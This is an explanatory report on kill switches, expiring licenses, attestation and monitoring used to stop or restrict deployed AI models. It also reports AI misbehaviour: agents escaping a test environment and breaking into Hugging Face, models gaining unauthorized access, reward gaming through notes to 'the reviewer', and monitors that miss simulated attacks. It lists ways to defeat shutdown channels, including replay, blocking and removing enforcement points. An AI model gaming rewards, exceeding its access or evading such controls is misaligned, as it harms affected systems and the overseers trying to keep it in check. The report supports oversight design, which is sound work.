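# The security of remote shutdown and capability restriction for deployed AI models

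## The parts of a remote off switch

A remote off switch for an AI model lets someone stop the model, or disable part of what it can do, after people have started using it. The idea comes from industrial safety. Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when instruments detect hazardous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) similarly defines the AI version as a way for an organization to rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to a harmful event. However, a refinery valve is in one place and belongs to the company that may need to close it. A strong AI system runs on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*), and some of those computers may belong to someone else.

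The control channel is the whole path between a person's decision to restrict a model and the enforcement point, the component that stops or limits the model. Where the enforcement point is and who can access it depend mostly on how the developer deployed the model.

### Weights, inference and three kinds of deployment

A trained model consists of weights, a long list of numbers that are set during training and determine the model's output for a given input. Running the model to get output is called inference. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), but its weights are no harder to copy than any other large file. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without anyone's permission.

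A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls. Users reach it over a network, through a chat application or an interface that lets their own programs send it requests. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can stop answering, for everyone or for one customer. Two Anthropic models were suspended this way in June 2026. Developers also have milder options. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a graduated restriction that starts with slowing a customer's requests, goes on to suspending the customer and retiring a version of the model, and ends with closing the whole platform. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each document at least some of these measures.

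Some customers cannot let their data leave their own network, so the developer installs the model inside it. The developer may then be unable to shut the model down. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, on the ground that the company was interfering in how the military used its technology. In the resulting lawsuit, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot manipulate its model Claude once the model is in classified military networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. The company argued that it has no visibility, no technical ability and no "kill switch" there, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that argument, but its claim is also what one would expect of a network closed to outsiders. NEPIC, a British industry group, says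 a shutdown command for a local machine works only if it has a way in from outside and the owner does not disable it.

Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and their release is irreversible. Websites that host the files can take them down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a corrected version. Users can retrain the model to undo its safety training, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Ansari finds that a monitoring system has nothing to attach to on a private machine with no network supervision. If the machine is rented, the cloud company that owns it can close the customer's account.

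Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as releasing them openly, except that nobody tested the model with release in mind. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centers may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### One order from start to finish

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a working control channel for its internal research, where staff run models in large numbers of automated jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports the steps OpenAI described. Each job registers with a central service and receives an identification number, which it attaches to every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips, checks that number with the service before it answers. To stop a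 job, a person or a monitoring system marks its number as stopped. The job's own code keeps running and can keep sending requests, but the engine's next check fails and the job receives no more output.

A remote shutdown needs someone with the authority to order it. Inside a company, internal rules decide who that is. Governments also want a role. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down advanced models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. DW reports that its sponsors want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown. Authority is of little use without a way to detect which agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) needs to be stopped. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI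 agents*) that the hard part is identifying that agent in time and proving afterward what it did. At OpenAI, when a monitor raises an alert, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios.

Next, the order needs proof of origin. Within one company's network, staff logins can provide much of that proof. An order that crosses the internet to a machine outside the sender's control needs a digital signature, a code that shows who sent the order and that nobody altered it. Then the order has to arrive, and the enforcement point has to act on it. This takes up to 35 seconds in Control Room, because the engines store recent permissions briefly to handle the volume of traffic. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

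An enforcement point can be outside the model. CrowdStrike's product terminates an agent where it runs, blocks it from restarting and cuts its access to the company network. A Salesforce product blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work, and an operator can apply the block to one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. These tools leave the model unchanged, so they suit a business that uses a model it does not control.

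Last, someone has to confirm that the order took effect. A developer can see whether its own servers have stopped running the model. Confirming this for a machine in someone else's building requires either an inspection or technical evidence that the owner cannot fake.

### Kill commands and expiring licenses

A kill command is a message that makes a running system stop. It works quickly while the connection is open, but a system that stops only on command keeps running if the connection fails or the person holding the machine cuts it. Engineers call such a system fail-open.

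An expiring license, by contrast, is fail-closed. The system holds a signed permission to run for a limited time or amount of work, and it stops when the permission runs out unless a new one has arrived, so losing contact eventually stops it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a scheme into the license, a meter that counts use against it, and a throttling action that slows or halts the system when the count runs out. The paper is about AI chips, where the case for licenses is strongest. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places that somebody has shielded and disconnected from the internet.

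The drawback is that accidents can also stop the system. Suppose a license lasts *T* hours and the system fetches a new one every *R* hours, with *R* smaller than *T*. If the authority decides to stop the system just after a renewal, it runs for another *T* hours. If the network breaks just before a renewal, the operator has *T* − *R* hours to repair it. With a three-day license renewed daily, the system can run for up to 72 hours after the authority decides to stop it, and the operator has at least 48 hours to fix an outage. Shorter licenses stop the system sooner but leave less time for repairs. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices for emergency renewals.

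Control Room combines elements of both designs. An operator can order a stop at any time, and each stored permission expires within 35 seconds, like a license. If the service goes down, model output stops. A company can accept that for its research jobs, but a hospital or an army might well prefer a system that fails open.

### Signatures, nonces and attestation

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically related numbers. The sender computes a code from the message and the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits both the message and the key pair, and the check fails if a single character has changed. The receiving machine stores only the public key, so a person who takes the machine apart and reads that key still cannot sign anything. The owner must not be able to replace the stored key, since an owner who swapped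 in a new public key could then sign licenses that the machine would accept. Petrie therefore builds the public key into the circuit itself, and O'Gara and colleagues want it in memory that nobody can modify.

A signature does not show when a license was signed, so without another check, a machine's owner could save one genuine license and present it again every day. A nonce, a number used once, prevents this. The machine generates a fresh number and sends it to the authority, the authority signs a license for that number, and the machine rejects licenses for any other number. Random numbers work if they are long enough. Petrie estimates that after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. A counter can also prevent reuse if the authority numbers its licenses upward and the machine rejects any number lower than the last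 one it used. O'Gara and colleagues add a device number to each license so that an owner cannot use one machine's license to unlock others.

Remote attestation is signed evidence from a chip about which hardware and software a machine is running. It can reveal that a remote machine no longer runs the software that obeys shutdown or restriction orders. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the roles. A protected part of the machine measures the rest and signs the result. A verifier compares the result with reference values for approved software, and a third party uses that comparison to decide whether to trust the machine. The verifier picks the nonce, a number used only once, because it needs to know that the evidence is fresh. In one of the document's examples, a manufacturer releases the key to an encrypted model only after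 the customer's device has passed, which gives the manufacturer some control over a model on hardware it does not own.

Attestation has two weak points. The machine's state can change right after it signs, and anyone who extracts the signing key can forge the evidence. The protected part is often a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recounts how researchers repeatedly broke Intel's early version, SGX, and treats this as a warning about the whole approach.

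### How a channel fails, and who attacks it

Each part of the channel has its own way of failing.

- Someone forges the order. A forged kill command shuts down a model that should be running; a forged license keeps one going that should have stopped.
- Someone replays a genuine old order or license. Nonces and counters exist to prevent this.
- Someone blocks the message. This defeats a kill command completely. Against a license it backfires on an owner who wants to keep running, but it gives a saboteur a way to shut down other people's systems.
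- The message arrives and the enforcement point ignores it, through a bug, a wrong setting or a stored permission that is still valid.
- Someone removes the enforcement point, or runs a copy of the model that never had one.
- Someone steals the private key and signs as many licenses as they like. Destroying every copy of the key also does damage, since no system that depends on renewal could ever run again.
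- The rightful holder abuses the key. The signature is genuine, so cryptography by itself does not help. Petrie's remedy for theft, a rule that several independent parties must sign together, also limits what one holder can do alone.

The owner of the machine is the most difficult adversary. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected owners from attackers, whereas here the users themselves could be the attackers, with physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who spend little and fear discovery, owners who spend heavily but in secret, and owners who attack openly.

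Outsiders have to break in before they can steal weights or keys or jam the channel, but an insider already has a login and possibly access to the signing key. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against insiders and criminal groups, while others have made no public security commitments.

A state can be any of these, and may also design or manufacture the chips or know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, including off switches, against a state that runs the model itself, and rated seventeen inadequate and the other three partial. These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and nobody tested them by attacking the mechanisms. A second rater scored seven of the twenty, but only on the separate question of readiness. Still, most of the mechanisms depend on the cooperation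 of whoever runs the model, which a hostile state would not give.

A remote off switch also depends on how the model behaves. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system built to evade them. People have to notice that something is wrong before they can use the switch, and the evidence so far concerns this first step. In tests for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

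What any of these adversaries can do depends on what they already hold, and that differs with the deployment.

| Deployment | Weights | Hardware | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Developer | Developer, or a cloud company that rents machines to it | Developer |
| Customer's network | Customer has a working copy; developer keeps the original | Customer | Customer controls access; developer holds a key only if the installation requires a license or a decryption key |
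| Open-weight | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the model, on owned or rented machines | Nobody, unless the chips themselves require a license |

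## Shutting down a model on the developer's own servers

A hosted model is the easiest kind to stop because the developer runs it. A request first reaches a gateway, a program that checks the sender's access key. This key is a secret string linked to a customer's account. The gateway passes the request to servers that hold the model's weights in their chips' memory and generate the answer. The developer can block a single customer at the gateway or stop the model for everyone at the servers.

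### From the gateway to the servers

The mildest way to withdraw a model completely is to refuse requests for it. The developer removes the model's name from the list the gateway accepts, and anyone who requests that model gets an error. The servers stay up, so the developer can reverse the decision by putting the name back. Answers already in progress may finish unless the developer also cuts open connections. The refusal covers only that gateway, and a company's own staff may reach the model by another route. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than those in its test environments.

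Revoking an access key stops the programs that use that key, which suits a stolen key or a single misbehaving application, but a customer with a second key can continue. Suspending the whole account disables all of its keys, though the customer can open another account under a different name or buy access through a reseller. Blocking a region is less exact because the developer usually infers the region from billing details or the request's network address, and a customer can disguise the address by routing traffic through another country.

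A developer can also reduce the computing capacity available to a model, which makes requests wait in a queue, or remove it entirely, which stops all responses. OpenAI did this selectively to its own research in July 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused inference in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A significant number of jobs involving its next model, Astra, were still waiting in mid-August.

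Stopping the servers ends everything running on them, including half-finished answers. The model's weights remain in storage, so staff can load them again.

### Going back to an earlier version

When the latest update is at fault, the developer can restore the previous version without interrupting the service. OpenAI did this voluntarily in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By its own account, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday as a quick remedy and began restoring the old version on Monday. Although OpenAI controlled every server and faced no opponent, it took about three days to decide on the rollback. The rollback itself took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

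A rollback requires a copy of the model saved before the fault appeared. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after staff saw signs that it was earning rewards without doing the assigned tasks. The model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic resumed training from a copy saved before the model picked up the habit. A rollback discards more work when the developer notices the fault later. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect a tendency to game rewards until late in training.

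### Copies on partner clouds and programs already running

Developers also sell their models through large cloud companies, where they may be unable to shut the models down themselves. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers through Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, part of the Bedrock documentation, AWS keeps a separate account in each region for each developer's models. Amazon's staff own and operate these accounts, and the developer has no access to them. When a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the software that runs it into those accounts. Anthropic therefore has to ask Amazon to turn Claude off in Bedrock.

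Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two hosting options for Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock. One runs on Microsoft's machines and the other on Anthropic's, and Anthropic operates the service in both. Customers may see little difference between Bedrock and Foundry, but in an emergency Anthropic would need Amazon's cooperation to stop the model on Bedrock, whereas it could act directly on the Foundry service.

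Products that other companies build on the model, such as coding assistants and note-taking tools, are downstream of the cloud providers. These companies have no copy of the weights, so they lose access to the model when their supplier does. How their products then behave depends on how their engineers wrote the software.

The same is true of agents. An ordinary program, often on the customer's computer, sends the model a request, carries out the action that comes back and then sends another request. Cutting off the model prevents it from making new decisions, but does not stop a script that the agent already started, close a server that it rented or cancel an email that it scheduled. It also does not revoke the agent's passwords for other services, which the customer controls. The program may also be written to switch to a different model when the first one fails, and the task then continues.

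### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, all of these layers had to respond on the same evening. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on the Friday, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend all access to its Fable and Mythos models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It published its account the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, identified the sender as the Commerce Department, which was using its export control powers. The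 letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It still complied, and switched off both models for every customer.

The public notices provide a rough timeline of the evening. IsDown, a service that copies companies' status pages, recorded *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) at 12:50 a.m. on June 13, apparently in Universal Time. That would be 8:50 p.m. Eastern on June 12, about three and a half hours after the letter. At 9:26 p.m. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the notice on Pingoru, a similar tracking site. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026)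 shows that the notes application Notion posted at 11:04 p.m. that it had disabled Fable 5.

These are announcement times, and the actual switch-off may have come earlier. They also include the hours that Anthropic presumably spent reading the letter, taking legal advice and deciding what to do, so they do not show how long the engineering took. The company also disputes how much notice it had. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the White House called the controls "a last resort", while Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

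Some products built on Fable 5 were disrupted more than others. GitHub (2026), which had added the model to its Copilot coding assistant three days earlier, suspended it across every version of Copilot and left the other Claude models in place. Notion kept customers' custom agents working by moving them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The chat tool of GitLab, another platform for software developers, had no such fallback. According to GitLab's record of the incident, *Duo* (2026), users who selected Fable 5 got an error. Error rates stayed high until engineers removed the model from the product, and users then had to choose a replacement by hand. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), an article on a small news site called The State of AI, reported that sessions already under way began to fail while new requests fell back to another model.

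On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised access on its own services from July 1 and said that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow as quickly as possible. Users had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before losing access for more than two weeks.

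### What customers lost

Every other Claude model kept working, so few customers lost more than the newest model and whatever they had built on it in three days. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) put the company's business customers at a reported 300,000 or more. Some subscribers also lost a promotion. Paying users were due to have Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22, according to *US government suspends access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Delante, 2026), a marketing agency's news digest. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in their plans again through July 7, up to half of their weekly usage limits.

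Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but some of them were doing work that was hard to interrupt. Allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. CEPA argued that the shutdown hurt network defenders, who routinely ask a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the repair. British member of parliament Alistair Carns wrote that researchers had been studying the model and "British hospitals were piloting it," as CXM (2026) reported. Hospitals in a pilot can usually go back to what they did before, but this would have been harder after a year of routine use.

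The European executives were mostly alarmed about that later stage. Marc Warner, the head of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could simply cut off access, and that customers had no ready alternative. Customers whose software could already use a second model fared best that evening, but in June the second model was usually another Claude model, which an order against the whole company would also have cut off.

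### Why the order hit everyone

The government had asked for a selective restriction, but the resulting restriction was total. Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A gateway can distinguish accounts and keys because it checks them on every request, but this one had no trustworthy record of users' citizenship.

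Blocking by region would have left foreign nationals in the United States with access, in breach of the order, and unnecessarily cut off Americans abroad. Asking people to declare their citizenship would have been quick, but anyone could have given a false answer. Verifying citizenship would have required collecting and examining identity documents from a very large number of users on a Friday night.

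Resellers made this even harder. When a programmer uses Claude through GitHub, Anthropic's direct customer is GitHub, and GitHub's customer may be the programmer's employer, but the nationality that matters is the programmer's. To filter by nationality, someone in that chain has to verify it, and every company between the verifier and the gateway has to enforce the result or pass it along. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

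A provider can carry out an order selectively only if its system records the attribute that the order names. Mythos 5 could partially return because Anthropic already knew which organizations its Mythos customers were. When the government approved a list of organizations on June 26, Anthropic could let in those on the list and keep out the rest. Similarly, OpenAI's later Control Room can stop a single research job because every request carries the job's number. GitHub could have cut off one company at a time, since Fable 5 was off by default there and an administrator at each business customer had to enable it.

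When the attribute is missing, whoever carries out the order must cut off either too much access or too little. A company under a legal order will nearly always cut off too much, as Anthropic did. Recording more attributes in advance would let developers carry out the next order more precisely, but they would then hold sensitive information on everyone they serve. A gateway that can sort users by citizenship also makes it easy to carry out an order against any nationality, including an unjust order. Organization, country of billing and model version are easier to record and less dangerous to hold. They would be enough to carry out many plausible orders, though not the one that arrived in June.

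### Stopping a model without waiting for an order

The June shutdown began with a letter, and people had several hours to act on it. There is much less time to stop an agent that has started attacking another company's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic described emergency procedures for this situation after the Hugging Face break-in and incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests.

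OpenAI's process begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model generates at each step. The detectors pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm starts then, so if both steps take the full 30 minutes, the agent has an hour before OpenAI expects those teams to pause it.

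Under OpenAI's rule, an agent must stop unless someone shows that it is harmless, whereas under an ordinary alarm it keeps running until someone proves that it is dangerous. An expiring license has the same default, but OpenAI's rule relies on staff to carry out the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the pause as automatic, which goes further than OpenAI's own wording. If the people on call slept through the page, nothing in OpenAI's published procedure would stop the agent. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since Axios reports that the company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

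OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, according to Axios. That test was done in hindsight on an attack the company had already studied, and the next attack may look different. Coverage was probably the larger failure in July. Before the incident, OpenAI closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. By August the company required the new system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra it extended the requirement to every use with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a developer has a constant financial reason to monitor less.

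Customers get a faster version, which OpenAI described in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026). Classifiers check the deployed model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the system may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues. For customers who connect their own programs to the model, the task stops, presumably because there may be no person to ask. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Letting the user approve the action makes sense if the model has acted against the user's wishes, but it offers little protection against a user who wanted the harmful action. For that, OpenAI relies on separate safeguards against misuse.

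In Anthropic's test environments, a classifier looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the environment, and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic designed it to block the action before it runs, end the task and then alert a person, so that stopping the model doesn't depend on someone responding. After pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, Anthropic added a similar classifier to them, modified so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Anthropic also asked outside organizations that test its less protected models to monitor each run continuously and end any that goes beyond its declared scope.

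Blocking first is safer against a fast agent if the classifier recognizes what the agent is doing. Axios reports that the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring earlier in 2026 and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for the rest it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterward, when it was too late to stop the agent.

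Waiting for a person to decide also has a weakness, which Anthropic has seen in a related part of its work. Its automated monitors flag training environments that a model could cheat in, and a human then decides whether each flag is justified. In the spring of 2026, flags came in faster than staff could handle them, and Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. OpenAI's responders work under a 30-minute limit that Anthropic's reviewers did not have. They are instructed to pause when in doubt, but they also know that each pause stops a colleague's expensive experiment.

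## Turning off one capability while the model keeps running

A program can verify that a model has stopped by checking whether its servers are still producing text, without having to understand the text. Stopping a model from helping with cyberattacks while it continues to write ordinary software is much harder, because it requires judging what each request means and why the person is making it.

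Anthropic described the problem when it published the rules behind Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which sort requests into four groups. It wants to block work such as writing ransomware and to allow debugging and installing security patches. The two groups in between cover dual-use work, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a company's systems at its request to find weak points, and may type exactly what a criminal would. Anthropic wrote that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorization, and the text of a request is poor evidence of either.

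Biology has the same difficulty because beneficial work can involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

### A restriction by place

Some partial restrictions are nearly as easy to check as a shutdown. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Rides on city streets continued. Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo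 also suspended freeway service in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Waymo's software already has each car's position and a map of the freeways, so it can leave freeways out of every route. Anyone who sees a Waymo on Route 101 with nobody at the wheel can report a breach of the restriction.

The department wanted the cars to stay out of active construction zones and respond properly to emergency vehicles. A rule limited to those situations would have disrupted much less of Waymo's business than a freeway ban, but it would have depended on the cars recognizing construction zones, which they kept failing to do. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the same weakness. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports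 that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective work. The department therefore chose a cruder rule that the cars could reliably follow, even though it also blocks every freeway trip that would have gone well. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that the cars can handle these situations.

### Removing tools and capping use

An AI developer can do something similar when the danger depends on a tool, which is a connection that lets the model act, for example by running code, searching the web or sending email. Once the developer deletes the connection, no prompt can restore it. OpenAI's pause in July worked similarly. It selected research jobs by the tools they could use, so nobody had to judge what each job was for.

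Anthropic removed a much smaller feature on September 1. Customers with new API accounts can no longer edit earlier text in a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Some people had used the feature for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. Existing accounts keep it until future models come out, when Anthropic expects a small number of customers to need to change their software.

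Removing tools from a hosted model has limited effect. A model with no tools can still write a harmful program for the user to run. Customers who build their own agents also attach their own tools, which the model's developer cannot remove.

A usage cap is just as mechanical, since the gateway only has to count. It works against harms that need many answers. It slows distillation, for example, although Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and each account would have its own allowance. A cap does not prevent a single dangerous answer. The weekly limit on Fable 5 after its return in July was a term of the subscription plans, not a safety measure.

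### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

For the rest, Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the conversation as it happens and block the main model when they detect a forbidden kind of request or answer. Anthropic also trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests, but a developer can replace a classifier after release without changing the model.

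Anthropic built its biology classifier by writing rules for what to block and allow, producing training examples from those rules, and then training and testing the classifier. According to an Anthropic help page, the checks on its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results. A user can therefore trigger a check with a document that someone else wrote.

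The developer also has to choose how cautious the classifier should be. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. A request that slips slightly past the classifier should still fall within this band and do little damage. Fable 5 had a much larger margin for cybersecurity than any earlier model, and in biology Anthropic began by blocking almost everything. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

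### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Legitimate users bear most of the burden of a classifier because attackers are rare. Suppose a hypothetical developer receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A good classifier might catch 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly block 0.5 percent of the legitimate ones. Each day it would block 950 harmful requests and about 500,000 legitimate ones.

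The classifier stops 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests. It also blocks 0.5 percent of the 99,999,000 legitimate requests, or about 500,000, so only about one blocked request in 530 is harmful. For at least half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier would have to wrongly block no more than about one legitimate request in 105,000.

Reviewing the blocked requests by hand is impractical, because at one minute each it would occupy more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. A second classifier can review them at lower cost. Suppose it catches 95 percent of the harmful requests that the first one flagged and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the legitimate ones. Together, the two classifiers stop about 900 harmful requests and block about 5,000 legitimate ones. The second classifier can also be large and slow, because it handles only 0.5 percent of the traffic. *Claude Debuts Another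 Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 works in stages like this, with a quick check of the model's internal activity on every request. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the two classifiers are likely to make some of the same mistakes on legitimate requests.

The estimate of 50 missed requests is also low, because someone whose request fails can rephrase it. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who made fourteen attempts would more likely than not succeed at least once. Developers therefore need to watch accounts over time as well as single requests. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on the new models for 30 days, including business customers' data, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

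### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Blocking a request does less harm to a legitimate user if another model answers it. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers and the user gets a notice of the switch. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered all flagged requests, and Anthropic later moved the biology ones to Opus 5. In the example above, this fallback would give half a million people a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

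Passing restricted tasks to a weaker model works only if that model is too weak to be dangerous and still good enough to be useful. It can also lower performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Anthropic says that weaker models completed the tasks where Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards intervened, which probably explains much of the gap.

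Anthropic at first hid one of its restrictions from users. When they asked Fable 5 for help developing advanced AI models, the system could deliberately weaken its answer, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or 30,000 requests a day in the example. Hiding a restriction has one advantage, because attackers who see a block know to try something else. But honest users could not know whether a poor answer came from the model's limits or from the developer's policy, and critics objected strongly. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the restriction visible. The software developer Willison (2026) noted this with approval but would have preferred that Anthropic drop the restriction entirely.

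### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

Pre-launch test results were good. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks with the classifiers on, though nobody tried to evade them in that test. One outside partner sent it single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known techniques for bypassing safeguards, and it complied with none. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours testing it and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first attempt.

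People have bypassed the safeguards on deployed models, including Fable 5, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. The bypass that led to the June suspension came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

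The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) summarized both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the flaws were minor and within reach of other public models, and said that the government already knew about them. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, noted in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that nothing on the public record shows which account is right.

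Anthropic later published more detail to support its account. In its tests, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could check it. It also admitted that Fable 5's safeguards normally block the behavior as a precaution, so even by the company's own account, the classifier had failed to block something it was meant to block.

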